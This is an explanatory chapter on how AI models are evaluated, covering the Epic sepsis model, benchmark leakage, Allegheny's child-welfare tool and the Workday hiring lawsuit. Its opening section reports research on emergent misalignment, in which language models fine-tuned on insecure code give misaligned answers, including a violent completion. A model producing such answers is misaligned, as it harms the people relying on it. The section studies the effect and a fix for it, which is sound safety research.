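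The measured rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting results, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They fine-tuned each open model on secure and on insecure code, with two seeds, and had it complete 240 neutral sentence openings three times each. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. When completing an opening about being betrayed by a trusted person, the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code version wrote about threatening the person with a gun and shooting them.

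The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but it appeared with both seeds in only two of the 12 open models. These were DeepSeek-V3.1, whose insecure-code versions scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower than the secure ones, and Qwen3-235B, with gaps of 1.0 and 1.2 points. In three other models, the gap was statistically significant with one seed but not the other, so a developer who tested a single run could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

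Other experiments have found the effect more readily. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5). That study used the eight original questions and large models, and Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. The subject of the training examples also matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the smaller Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

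Schreiber and Goldstein argue that the effect comes from training for too long. They saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and found that it usually learned the task before its other answers changed. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the task by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the effect and kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. They could not save copies of GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, to 3 per cent of the original value. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance.

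Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules for one narrow task and found no strong run that was better aligned overall with a similar or lower training loss. Schreiber and Goldstein's result is compatible with this, because they accepted slightly less learning in exchange for better behaviour, while Zhang and colleagues looked for better behaviour without any loss of learning. Early stopping worked less well when the training examples were closer to the harm. It prevented the spread to untruthful answers in 67 per cent of cases when the model was fine-tuned on medical examples. A developer therefore has to test each saved copy on questions unrelated to the task and compare it with a version fine-tuned on harmless examples.

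## Evaluation: a hospital sepsis model that did worse than its developer reported

A hospital that buys a model usually has only the developer's report of how well it works. The developer tested it on other patients, and sometimes on a different question from the one the hospital's doctors need answered.

Both problems arose with the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. More than half of American hospitals use records software from Epic Systems, which released the model in 2018 to warn staff which patients were at risk. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

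### Epic's figures and Michigan's

According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters recorded at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model adds up weighted items from a patient's record to produce a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

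The University of Michigan's hospital set its threshold at 6. It paused the alerts in April 2020 because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The arrival of Covid-19 patients may have been partly responsible.

Michigan researchers also did an external validation, which means testing a model on data from a place or period its developer did not use. They used 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, before the pandemic. Malcom reports an AUROC of 0.63 in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 per cent), although it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all hospitalisations. The table gives the remaining numbers, rounded where they depend on the 18 per cent.

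| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,080 | 6,920 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,820 | 31,530 |
| All | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Dividing 6,920 by 843 shows that staff would have to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. The same result comes from the rates:

patients to check per case = alert rate / (share with sepsis × share of cases found)

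This gives 0.18 / (0.066 × 0.33), or about 8. The number depends heavily on how common the condition is. In a hospital with half as much sepsis, a model with the same error rates would require about 16 checks per case.

Many of the 843 patients did not need the alert, because all but 183 of them got antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The model therefore raised about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment it might have sped up.

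### Epic's reply and the disputed start of sepsis

Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that hospitals do before they use the model. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's statement that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would want a higher threshold. Epic also argued that staff might have missed the 183 patients without the model.

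A higher threshold would have cut the false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than 67 per cent of cases. The threshold also cannot explain the low AUROC, which does not depend on the choice of threshold.

Different definitions of sepsis explain more of the difference in results. No single test establishes whether a patient has sepsis or when it began. Epic counted patients whose hospitals had billed for sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had in effect trained its model to predict which sepsis cases clinicians would recognise, and when.

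A later study at another hospital supports this explanation. It identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Epic's figure may therefore have been a fair measure of what Epic tested. But a hospital that wants an early warning needs to know whether the model can find patients with sepsis whom its doctors have not yet recognised.

### Predictions made after the doctor has acted

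Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested that directly in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9 per cent involved sepsis, and took the highest score the model gave each patient. They then repeated the calculation several times, each time with fewer of the scores. The strictest version kept only scores from before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis. The signs were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen.

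| Scores included | AUROC | Cases found | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than chance. The last column shows the same thing, since someone picking patients at random would also have been right about 5 per cent of the time.

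The earlier validation counted the model's predictions up to the point when a patient met the sepsis criteria. That cutoff is too late, because in 85 per cent of the sepsis cases doctors had ordered a test or treatment before then.

An example shows how this can raise a model's AUROC. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with sepsis and 900 without, and doctors order antibiotics for 90 of the patients with sepsis and 90 of those without. A model that scores every patient with an order as 1 and everyone else as 0 only alerts doctors who already suspect an infection. Its AUROC is still 0.90, because if each patient with sepsis is paired with each patient without, it ranks 81 per cent of the pairs correctly and ties on another 18 per cent, which count half. Before the doctors place their orders, it scores everyone as 0, and its AUROC is 0.50.

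Epic's model included antibiotics among its features. Its AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, when Kamran and colleagues excluded only the scores from after doctors ordered a blood culture, which they tend to do when they strongly suspect sepsis. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the data probably encode clinicians' suspicions, perhaps unintentionally.

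But predicting earlier is also harder, because the record contains less. By the first sign of treatment, patients had a median of 22 orders on file, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by more, 0.15 compared with 0.09, so its reliance on doctors probably accounts for some of the loss but not all.

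Using each patient's highest score may also have made both models look worse than they were. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) points out that longer stays produce higher maximum scores by chance alone. At Michigan, patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours.

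### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a more flexible method, takes its labels from a clinical definition called Sepsis-3, and lets each hospital retrain it on local patient data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. The new version did better than the old one at all four, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Its AUROCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers kept only scores from before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis. The worst fault of the first version therefore seems largely gone.

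The old version's AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84 in the same test, compared with 0.47 to 0.63 in the Michigan studies. The choice of patients helps to explain the difference. Wong and colleagues included people who visited an emergency department and went home, most of whom are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) studied 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, 68 per cent of which were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home. The new version's AUROC was 0.89 over all encounters, but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department.

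A model's measured performance also depends on whether evaluators count patients or individual predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 31,951 hospital visits without retraining it locally. They scored it once per patient, then hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction.

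| Study of the second version | Method of scoring | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Once per stay | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| | Every prediction, sepsis within 12 hours | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Once per stay | 0.89 |
| | Once per stay, before any lactate order | 0.75 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Once per stay | 0.86 |
| | Hour by hour, sepsis within 8 hours | 0.62 |
| | The same, with alerts muted for 8 hours after each one | 0.53 |

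In Tuttle and colleagues' data, the model produced six false alerts for each true one when scored once per patient, and 24 when scored hour by hour. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences. Wong and colleagues calculate that a hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within 12 hours. Muting repeated alerts reduces the workload but can suppress an alert just before sepsis starts.

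Results also depend on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tried three common definitions, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. They report no significant loss of performance before treatment, which fits their results for blood cultures and antibiotics but seems inconsistent with the fall in AUROC to 0.75 before lactate orders.

Even Sepsis-3 depends on doctors' actions, because these studies count a patient as a case only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated are therefore missing from the results, although an early warning could help them most. The Michigan test of the new version also left out many patients who became ill quickly. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, which excluded 30 per cent of the hospital's sepsis cases.

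### Performance across hospitals and effects on patients

An external validation result from one hospital may not hold at another. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the model's first version at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, and its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The AUROC of another developer's model, trained on American intensive care data, fell from 0.84 to 0.67 when researchers applied it in Berlin. Accuracy does not always drop at new sites, however. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96 at all four sites where they tested Sepsis Watch.

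In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, reviewed 22 external studies of Epic's tools covering more than 2.3 million patients.

| Epic tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Average AUROC in external studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
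| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The shortfall ranges from almost nothing to 0.15. The sepsis average comes from only three studies, two of them at Michigan over overlapping periods, so it probably counts some hospitalisations twice. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies tested first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate and adapt its tools locally. Both points are fair, but each hospital must then find out for itself whether the product works there, and Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals install such tools without testing them.

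A good AUROC would not show that alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues found one study that reported better outcomes with Epic's model. The odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44 per cent lower after a hospital introduced the alert than before. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and an alert can lead staff to record milder cases. If a hospital goes from 20 deaths among 100 recorded cases to 21 among 150, its death rate falls from 20 to 14 per cent without anyone being saved. Another study, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found that patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when the hospital used the model. A randomised comparison of the new version with a hospital's existing alerts would separate the model's effect from changes in recording.

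### Leakage beyond medicine

Kamran and colleagues describe the fault in the first version as label leakage. Leakage occurs when a model is trained or tested with information that would not be available in real use, which inflates its score. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts leakage into three main types.

| Type | Example |
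|---|---|
| The training and test data are not properly separate | A team chooses its features using all the records, then sets some aside for the test |
| The model uses a feature it should not have | A model predicts high blood pressure from prescriptions for blood pressure drugs |
| The test cases differ from those of interest | A model that is meant to forecast next year is tested on years before its training data |

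Even simple duplication noticeably inflates test scores. A model that is right about 70 per cent of new cases will score 76 per cent if a fifth of the test records also appear in its training data and it has memorised them.

Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews in which researchers had found leakage in their own fields. Their 2023 paper counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and the online list later grew to 648 papers in 30 fields. The problem is widespread, but these counts can't tell us what share of papers have it because they include only fields where somebody looked. Correcting leakage can overturn a paper's main claim. When Kapoor and Narayanan removed it from studies that used complex models to predict civil wars, the models did little better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method.

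Reporting checklists set out what researchers should disclose so that readers can spot such errors. REFORMS, which Kapoor, Narayanan and others published in 2024 for science that uses machine learning, has 32 questions, including how researchers kept training and test data apart and why each feature is legitimate. TRIPOD+AI is a similar checklist for medical prediction models, and both Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues followed it. A checklist can require researchers to state when a feature enters the record, but someone who knows the hospital still has to recognise that an antibiotic order comes too late to be a useful predictor.

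### Faults in the tests for language models

Developers of language models compare them on shared sets of problems called benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading benchmark for programming, has 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a bug, and writes a fix. The benchmark then runs tests to check whether the fix works. OpenAI released this set in 2024 after paying programmers to remove unfair problems from a larger one.

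In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The problems and their solutions were public, and models had seen some of them in training, which is the first type of leakage in the table and raises scores. OpenAI also found that many of the tests rejected correct solutions, for instance by requiring a function name that the description never mentioned. It audited 138 problems that one of its models had not solved reliably and found serious flaws in about 59 per cent of them, which is at least 16 per cent of the whole set.

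The two faults push scores in opposite directions, but they can also combine. A model that has memorized the original correction may pass because it can reproduce the unmentioned function name, while a model that solves the problem independently fails. A higher score may then reflect better memory rather than better programming.

The software that runs a benchmark can introduce its own errors. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 of these programs, known as evaluation harnesses, which load the model and the problems, collect the answers and calculate the scores. The study used language models to classify 16,560 issues that users and developers had reported. About 41 per cent concerned the stage at which a harness connects to models, datasets and automated judges, and 8.3 per cent, or nearly 1,400, concerned errors in scoring.

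These reports include requests for new features and complaints about missing instructions, so not all of them describe faults. But scoring errors may be underreported, since they are easy to overlook. A harness that cannot connect to a model stops with an error message. If it instead fails to recognise 5 per cent of correct answers, it gives a model that deserves 80 per cent a score of 76, without an error message. Few harnesses help users notice such errors. Only 13 of the 57 estimate the uncertainty in a score, and five warn when a score drops between runs.

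## People using a model's score: child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

A model's effects depend partly on the people who read its scores. They may follow a wrong score or ignore a correct one, and testing the model on past records cannot show which they will do. Organisations often defend a model by saying that a person makes the final decision, as the Home Office did with police face searches. Researchers have checked this defence in unusual detail in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare hotline staff have used a risk score since August 2016.

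### What the call worker sees and can override

A friend, a former partner or an anonymous caller might tell the hotline that parents are neglecting a child. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse. For reports of a more general risk of harm, staff can investigate the family or dismiss the report. If they choose wrongly, they can put a family through a traumatic investigation or leave a child in danger.

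The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores these discretionary reports from 1 to 20. Its developers trained the first version on county records from 2010 to 2014 on child-welfare history, criminal justice, public mental health services and welfare benefits. One model predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years, and another whether the child would go into foster care within two years. Staff saw the higher of the two scores. If a report named several children, staff saw the highest score among them.

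Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues describe the screening process in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). A caseworker gathers information about the family, recommends an investigation or a dismissal, and only then runs the tool. A supervisor reads the report and the score and makes the final decision. In the tool's first version, a foster-care score of 18 or more made an investigation "mandatory", but the supervisor could still dismiss the report by recording a reason. Supervisors did so for 21 per cent of the children with this label.

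The second version, introduced in November 2018, no longer used data on welfare benefits and predicted only removal from the home. The rules for using the score have also changed, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Staff see a "high-risk protocol" message instead of a number when the score is 18 to 20 and the household has a child under 16. They see a "low-risk protocol" message when the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. Each message sets a default decision, which a supervisor can override. The staff who investigate the family never see the score.

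### When the scores were wrong

For over a year, some of the scores were wrong because the live database returned zeros for some of the model's inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study whether workers followed the tool when its score was wrong. This was a rare opportunity, because introducing such errors into real cases on purpose would have been unethical. The researchers compared the scores that workers had seen for 11,802 reports with the scores the tool should have shown. Most of the errors were small.

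The researchers first checked whether the tool had changed workers' decisions at all, since workers who ignored every score would also have ignored the wrong ones. Staff investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after the tool was introduced. But among reports whose correct score met the mandatory threshold, they investigated 58 per cent before the tool and 71 per cent afterwards.

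Among reports with similar displayed scores, from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others. The results of the investigations supported these choices. The county later opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families.

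Workers corrected less for scores that were too high than for scores that were too low. They investigated 66 per cent of the reports that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake. At lower scores, they treated reports with inflated scores much like reports with correct ones. Their judgement therefore helped children whose risk the tool had underestimated more than it helped families the tool had wrongly flagged.

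These results show that workers kept using other information, but not that they recognised when a score was wrong. Workers could still open the county's records, which still showed the family history that the tool had counted as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues also think it mattered that staff had learned the job before the tool was introduced, and they leave open whether later recruits would do as well.

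### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues considered a hypothetical policy in which the tool made the decisions alone. Every child with a correct score of 15 or more would be investigated, and nobody else. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points under the workers' actual decisions. The county then sent the team a corrected dataset, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table gives the new shares of children investigated.

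| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The last two rows are not quite comparable, because the hypothetical policy would have investigated about 59 per cent of these children, while the workers investigated 47 per cent. But the mandatory label alone, which covered only about a quarter of children, had a gap of 11.7 points, so the policy's extra investigations probably do not explain the whole difference.

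The corrected data reversed another result. The original paper found that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0 per cent of children and the workers for 46.5 per cent. The corrected figures were 48.4 per cent for the tool and 50.4 per cent for the workers. An investigation counted as right if the child later went into foster care or someone soon reported the child again. Because an investigation can lead to foster care, this measure is a poor test of both the tool and the workers, and the team no longer claims that one was more accurate.

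To find out why workers disagreed with the tool, the researchers watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021. One caseworker complained that the score ignored the allegation itself, even if the caller said a father had killed the mother in front of the children. Nine of the 13 thought the tool scored families too high if they had long histories with public services and too low if they did not. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who considered a prison sentence from ten years earlier irrelevant to the family's present situation. Five caseworkers also made allowances for racial bias in who gets reported, but others said they had not been trying to narrow the racial gap. The interviews took place three years after the decisions in the table, when staff were using a later version of the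 tool, so they can only suggest why workers made those decisions.

The model predicts what may happen to a family over two years, but the caseworker has to decide whether somebody should visit now. Suresh and Guttag call this kind of mismatch deployment bias. In one case, a family received the highest score, 20, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in an investigation. Several workers also doubted that foster care was a good measure of abuse. One pointed out that only the agency can remove children, so the agency's own involvement raises the risk that the model predicts.

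### The county's defence and its critics

The county argues that decisions were worse before the tool, when staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. It also credits the tool with reducing racial disparities, citing mainly a 2023 study by Rittenhouse and colleagues in which the gap between Black and white children with the highest scores fell from 10.6 to 1.8 points.

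This finding is compatible with the 17.9-point gap for the tool alone. Suppose 60 per cent of Black children reported to the hotline have high scores, compared with 40 per cent of white children. If staff investigate exactly these children, Black and white children with the same score are investigated at the same rate, but the overall rates are still 60 and 40 per cent. Closing the gap at each score is an improvement only if the scores reflect real danger equally well for both groups.

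*Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, records an American Civil Liberties Union analysis that found higher investigation rates for Black families and higher model scores for households with disabled residents. The county's 2024 paper also summarises discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, who feared wider surveillance and wanted the money to go to families instead. The county considers these concerns unjustified and notes that the participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps.

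Some of the staff were sceptical too. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed screeners for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. According to the county, the screeners did not know which data the tool used. Some reran the tool with slightly different details to work out how it behaved, and some felt pressure to follow it.

*Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an undated page by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services on the county's website, presents the tool as currently in use. The page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, but the model predicts removal from the home, a proxy for harm.

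### Online participants who did worse than the model

Experiments on the internet gave a less encouraging picture of human judgement. For Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, 554 people each read short profiles of 25 real American defendants. They estimated the chance that each defendant, if released before trial, would be arrested or miss a court date. A randomly chosen group also saw a model's estimate. The researchers knew what each defendant had gone on to do, and scored every prediction as follows:

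score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant was arrested or missed court, and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 20 per cent for someone who did neither therefore scores 1 − 0.2², or 0.96.

| | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without the model | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Participants with the model | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

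The model's advice improved participants' predictions, but copying it would have improved them more. Participants also used the advice differently depending on the defendant's race. Green and Chen measured the model's influence as the fraction of the distance to its estimate that participants moved. When the model estimated a higher risk than unaided participants did, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. If unaided participants predicted 30 per cent and the model estimated 40, the average prediction would rise to 36.8 per cent for a Black defendant and 35.4 for a white one. Participants also went above the model's estimate more often for Black defendants (30 per cent of predictions) than for white ones (22 per cent). They tended to do so for people with prior convictions, which the model had already taken into account.

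Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested five ways of presenting a model's estimate to 1,156 people judging defendants and 732 judging loans. Participants could not tell how accurate the model was under any of the five, and racial bias appeared under all five in the defendant task. Explaining the estimate did not make participants' predictions more accurate. Telling them the true outcome after each case made their predictions less accurate, because they began to predict risks close to 0 or 100 per cent.

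Asking participants for their own prediction before showing them the model's worked best. In predictions about defendants, this method achieved 60 per cent of the possible improvement over unaided judgement, compared with 46 per cent when participants saw the model's prediction from the start. It also cut the racial difference in the model's influence from 0.38 to 0.07.

### Why the results differ

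Allegheny's caseworkers already follow that order, making a recommendation before they run the tool. They also have information the model lacks, such as what the caller said. Green and Chen's participants saw only the model's five inputs plus the defendant's race and gender, so they had little basis for improving on its predictions and were more likely to add error. This difference in information is probably the most important one between the studies.

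Training and high stakes may help, but they are not enough. American judges have both and can overrule a score, yet Cheng and colleagues cite research in which judges' departures from a bail tool widened racial gaps. The right to override cannot explain the difference by itself, because the online participants could also enter any number. The studies also measured different things. Green and Chen compared accuracy, and nobody has shown that Allegheny's workers are more accurate than their tool.

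Accuracy may not be the right goal either. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that officials have to balance risk against other aims. A score that makes them focus on risk could improve their predictions but worsen their decisions.

Two newer studies suggest that over-reliance is not the main danger when child-welfare staff use these tools. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado. Staff with access to the tool became less likely to investigate families with high scores and more likely to investigate those with low scores. Yet access reduced the racial gap in investigations among low-scoring children, perhaps because a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying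 on a stereotype. If so, a tool can improve decisions even when people do not follow it, and how often they agree with its scores is a poor measure of its value.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the model gave too much weight to the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match the score. A tool used this way may have little effect, good or bad.

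### What a human in the loop can catch

A person can correct a model's error in a particular case if they have information that the model lacks and the authority to act on it. Requiring somebody to review each score does not guarantee that the reviewer has either. Staff in Allegheny had both and compensated for many of the wrong scores, but the fault in the database still lasted until December 2017. Overriding one family's score also leaves the model predicting the same target for the next family.

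People can also introduce their own bias. In their 2023 survey of fairness research, Black and colleagues found no method for correcting bias from the human part of a system. An agency can at least measure this bias by recording each worker's recommendation before the score appears, then comparing how the final decisions differ by race. Faults in the scores need a separate check. Recalculating a sample of scores from the stored records each month would probably have exposed the false zeros within weeks.

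## Who answers for a decision: hiring software, audits and the law

In Allegheny County, one public agency chose the screening tool, runs it and answers questions about it. In hiring, these roles are usually split. A software company builds the tool, an employer rents it and chooses its settings, and the applicant sees an online form and perhaps, later, a rejection. An applicant who suspects discrimination cannot tell whether a model scored the application, and the developer and the employer can each blame the other. A federal court in California is considering who is legally responsible in a case against Workday, whose customers reportedly include two-thirds of the Fortune 500.

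### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and was rejected every time, according to Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application. His CV names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so a model could infer his race even if race is not an input. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its models on employers' existing staff, which could reproduce past hiring bias. Workday denies this.

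The first dispute was whether anti-discrimination law covered Workday, since it was not the employer. Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* recounts that the court dismissed the original complaint in January 2024 because Mobley had not shown that Workday might be an employment agency. He then argued that Workday was the employers' agent, meaning they had delegated part of their work to it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on that basis.

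*Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a summary by the law firm Seyfarth, sets out the judge's reasoning. Employers traditionally decide whom to reject and whom to interview. If they had delegated that job to Workday's software, as Mobley alleged, Workday was acting for them. Spreadsheets and email are different because employers use them in hiring without delegating responsibility to them.

The judge was also worried about a gap in the law. If a developer secretly programmed its software to reject everyone who had attended a historically Black college, the employers using it would not know, so they would not have discriminated intentionally. If the law did not cover the developer, nobody would be liable. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* notes that the court had asked the parties a similar question.

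The court assumed Mobley's allegations were true, as courts do at this stage, so its ruling did not establish that Workday's tools reject anyone unfairly. The court also dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. The remaining claim is for disparate impact, the doctrine behind the search for a less discriminatory alternative to Upstart's lending model.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join by signing up. The legal test at this stage was easy to meet, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Mobley only had to describe a common policy, and the court accepted Workday's use of its recommendation system as one. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) put the number of people who might qualify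 in the millions.

Workday has since tried to narrow the case, with little success. It asked the judge to exclude people screened by HiredScore, a product it acquired after Mobley sued, but she refused, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reports. In March 2026 she also rejected its argument that applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims about age.

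In March, Lin dismissed some of the claims under California law and the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma. She found that the complaint did not explain how the software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities, and gave the plaintiffs three weeks to amend it. According to HR Dive (2026), they replied that the tools use career gaps and patterns of medical leave, which are often correlated with illness. In June she let the California claims go ahead because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Hoff (2026), in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

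### Workday's defence

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which could cover people who had never signed up. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

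- Workday made none of the hiring decisions. Recruiters and managers at each employer did.
- The three disputed features came from two different companies and were trained on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- For most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that any of these features scored them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that the plaintiffs obtained do not include it.
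- Applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is weak because most applications fail with or without a model. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. A better test would compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at employers with the features on and at employers with them off, but that requires data on age.

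Workday also says it does not train its tools to use or identify race, age or disability. The hospital model that predicted spending did not use race either, and it still ranked Black patients too low. Leaving out such information can also make a disparity impossible to measure, as with age, for which the data are missing.

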